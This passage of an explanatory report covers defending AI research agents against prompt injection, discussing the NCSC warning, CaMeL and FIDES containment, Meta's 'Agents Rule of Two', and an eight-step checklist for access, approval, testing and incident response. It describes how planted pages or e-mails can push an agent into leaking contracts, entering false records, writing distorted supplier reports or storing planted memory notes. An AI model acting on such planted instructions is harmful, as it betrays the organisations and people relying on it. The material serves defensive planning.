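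In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. A program can send a database its command and an outsider's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command, but language models have no equivalent. The centre therefore advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than wait for a complete fix. Luo and colleagues cite a similar argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that agents may always be susceptible.

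The firm guarantees that the developers of CaMeL and FIDES offer are consistent with this, because they cover what the whole system can do, not whether text can manipulate a model. Costa and colleagues accept that an e-mail could still manipulate the isolated model into producing an empty summary. It is quite possible that nobody will build a model that can't be manipulated, but that a company can still stop a manipulated model from sending out its contracts.

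The disagreement matters more for research than for other work. Containment can protect files, payments and outgoing mail. It offers much less protection when the product is the model's conclusion, because a report can recommend the wrong supplier without breaking any rule about where data may go.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a rule of thumb for containment. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things: read untrustworthy material, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision. The rule resembles Willison's warning about data theft, but it also covers harmful actions.

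The supplier review needs all three properties, so Meta's rule requires a person to supervise it. Dividing the agent into three parts comes close to satisfying the rule for each part. The file reader and the report writer have private data but cannot send it out directly, while the web searcher can send data out but has no private files. However, the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues shows that parts that are safe separately can form an unsafe system. The links between the parts, especially the list of proposed searches, therefore need as much care as the parts themselves.

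Meta's rule is easy to remember and check, which is probably its main advantage over FIDES, but it is crude. An agent that reads strangers' pages and edits a public database satisfies the rule if it has no access to private data, yet a planted page could still make it enter false records. The rule also doesn't prevent an agent that reads only public pages from writing a distorted report.

### An order of decisions

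Failures often begin long before anyone notices them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the point where a failure appears from the point where someone created the conditions for it. For example, a leak during a search may result from a permission that somebody granted when installing the agent. An organisation should therefore decide what an agent can access before it spends money on filters and monitoring.

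1. **Choose the tasks.** Decide which questions need private data at all. Give the others to an agent that can read only public pages.
2. **Limit access.** Give the agent its own identity, open only the files and tools that the task needs, and check the user's permissions during each search. Correct old sharing mistakes first.
3. **Keep private files and web searches apart.** For sensitive work, use separate processes and pass only approved searches between them. If the product can't do this, remove either the private files or the live web access.
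4. **Control what leaves.** Find out which searches, page requests, images and messages the product can send, and which companies receive them.
5. **Reserve approval for serious actions.** Require it for messages, logins and changes to records, and for the list of searches when the subject is confidential.
6. **Match the review to the decision.** Name the person who will check the main claims, and require evidence from outside the web before an expensive or irreversible step.
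7. **Test the finished system.** Plant harmless marked facts in test files and look for them in the agent's searches. Include attackers who adapt to the defences, and repeat the tests when the provider changes the model or someone adds a connector.
8. **Prepare for an incident.** Decide who can stop the agent and how to reach the provider. After a leak, staff should save the logs, disconnect the accounts, replace exposed passwords and keys, and delete any planted notes from the agent's memory. They also have to find out who received the affected reports, withdraw them and reopen the decisions that relied on them, and tell the people whose data leaked where the law or a contract requires it.
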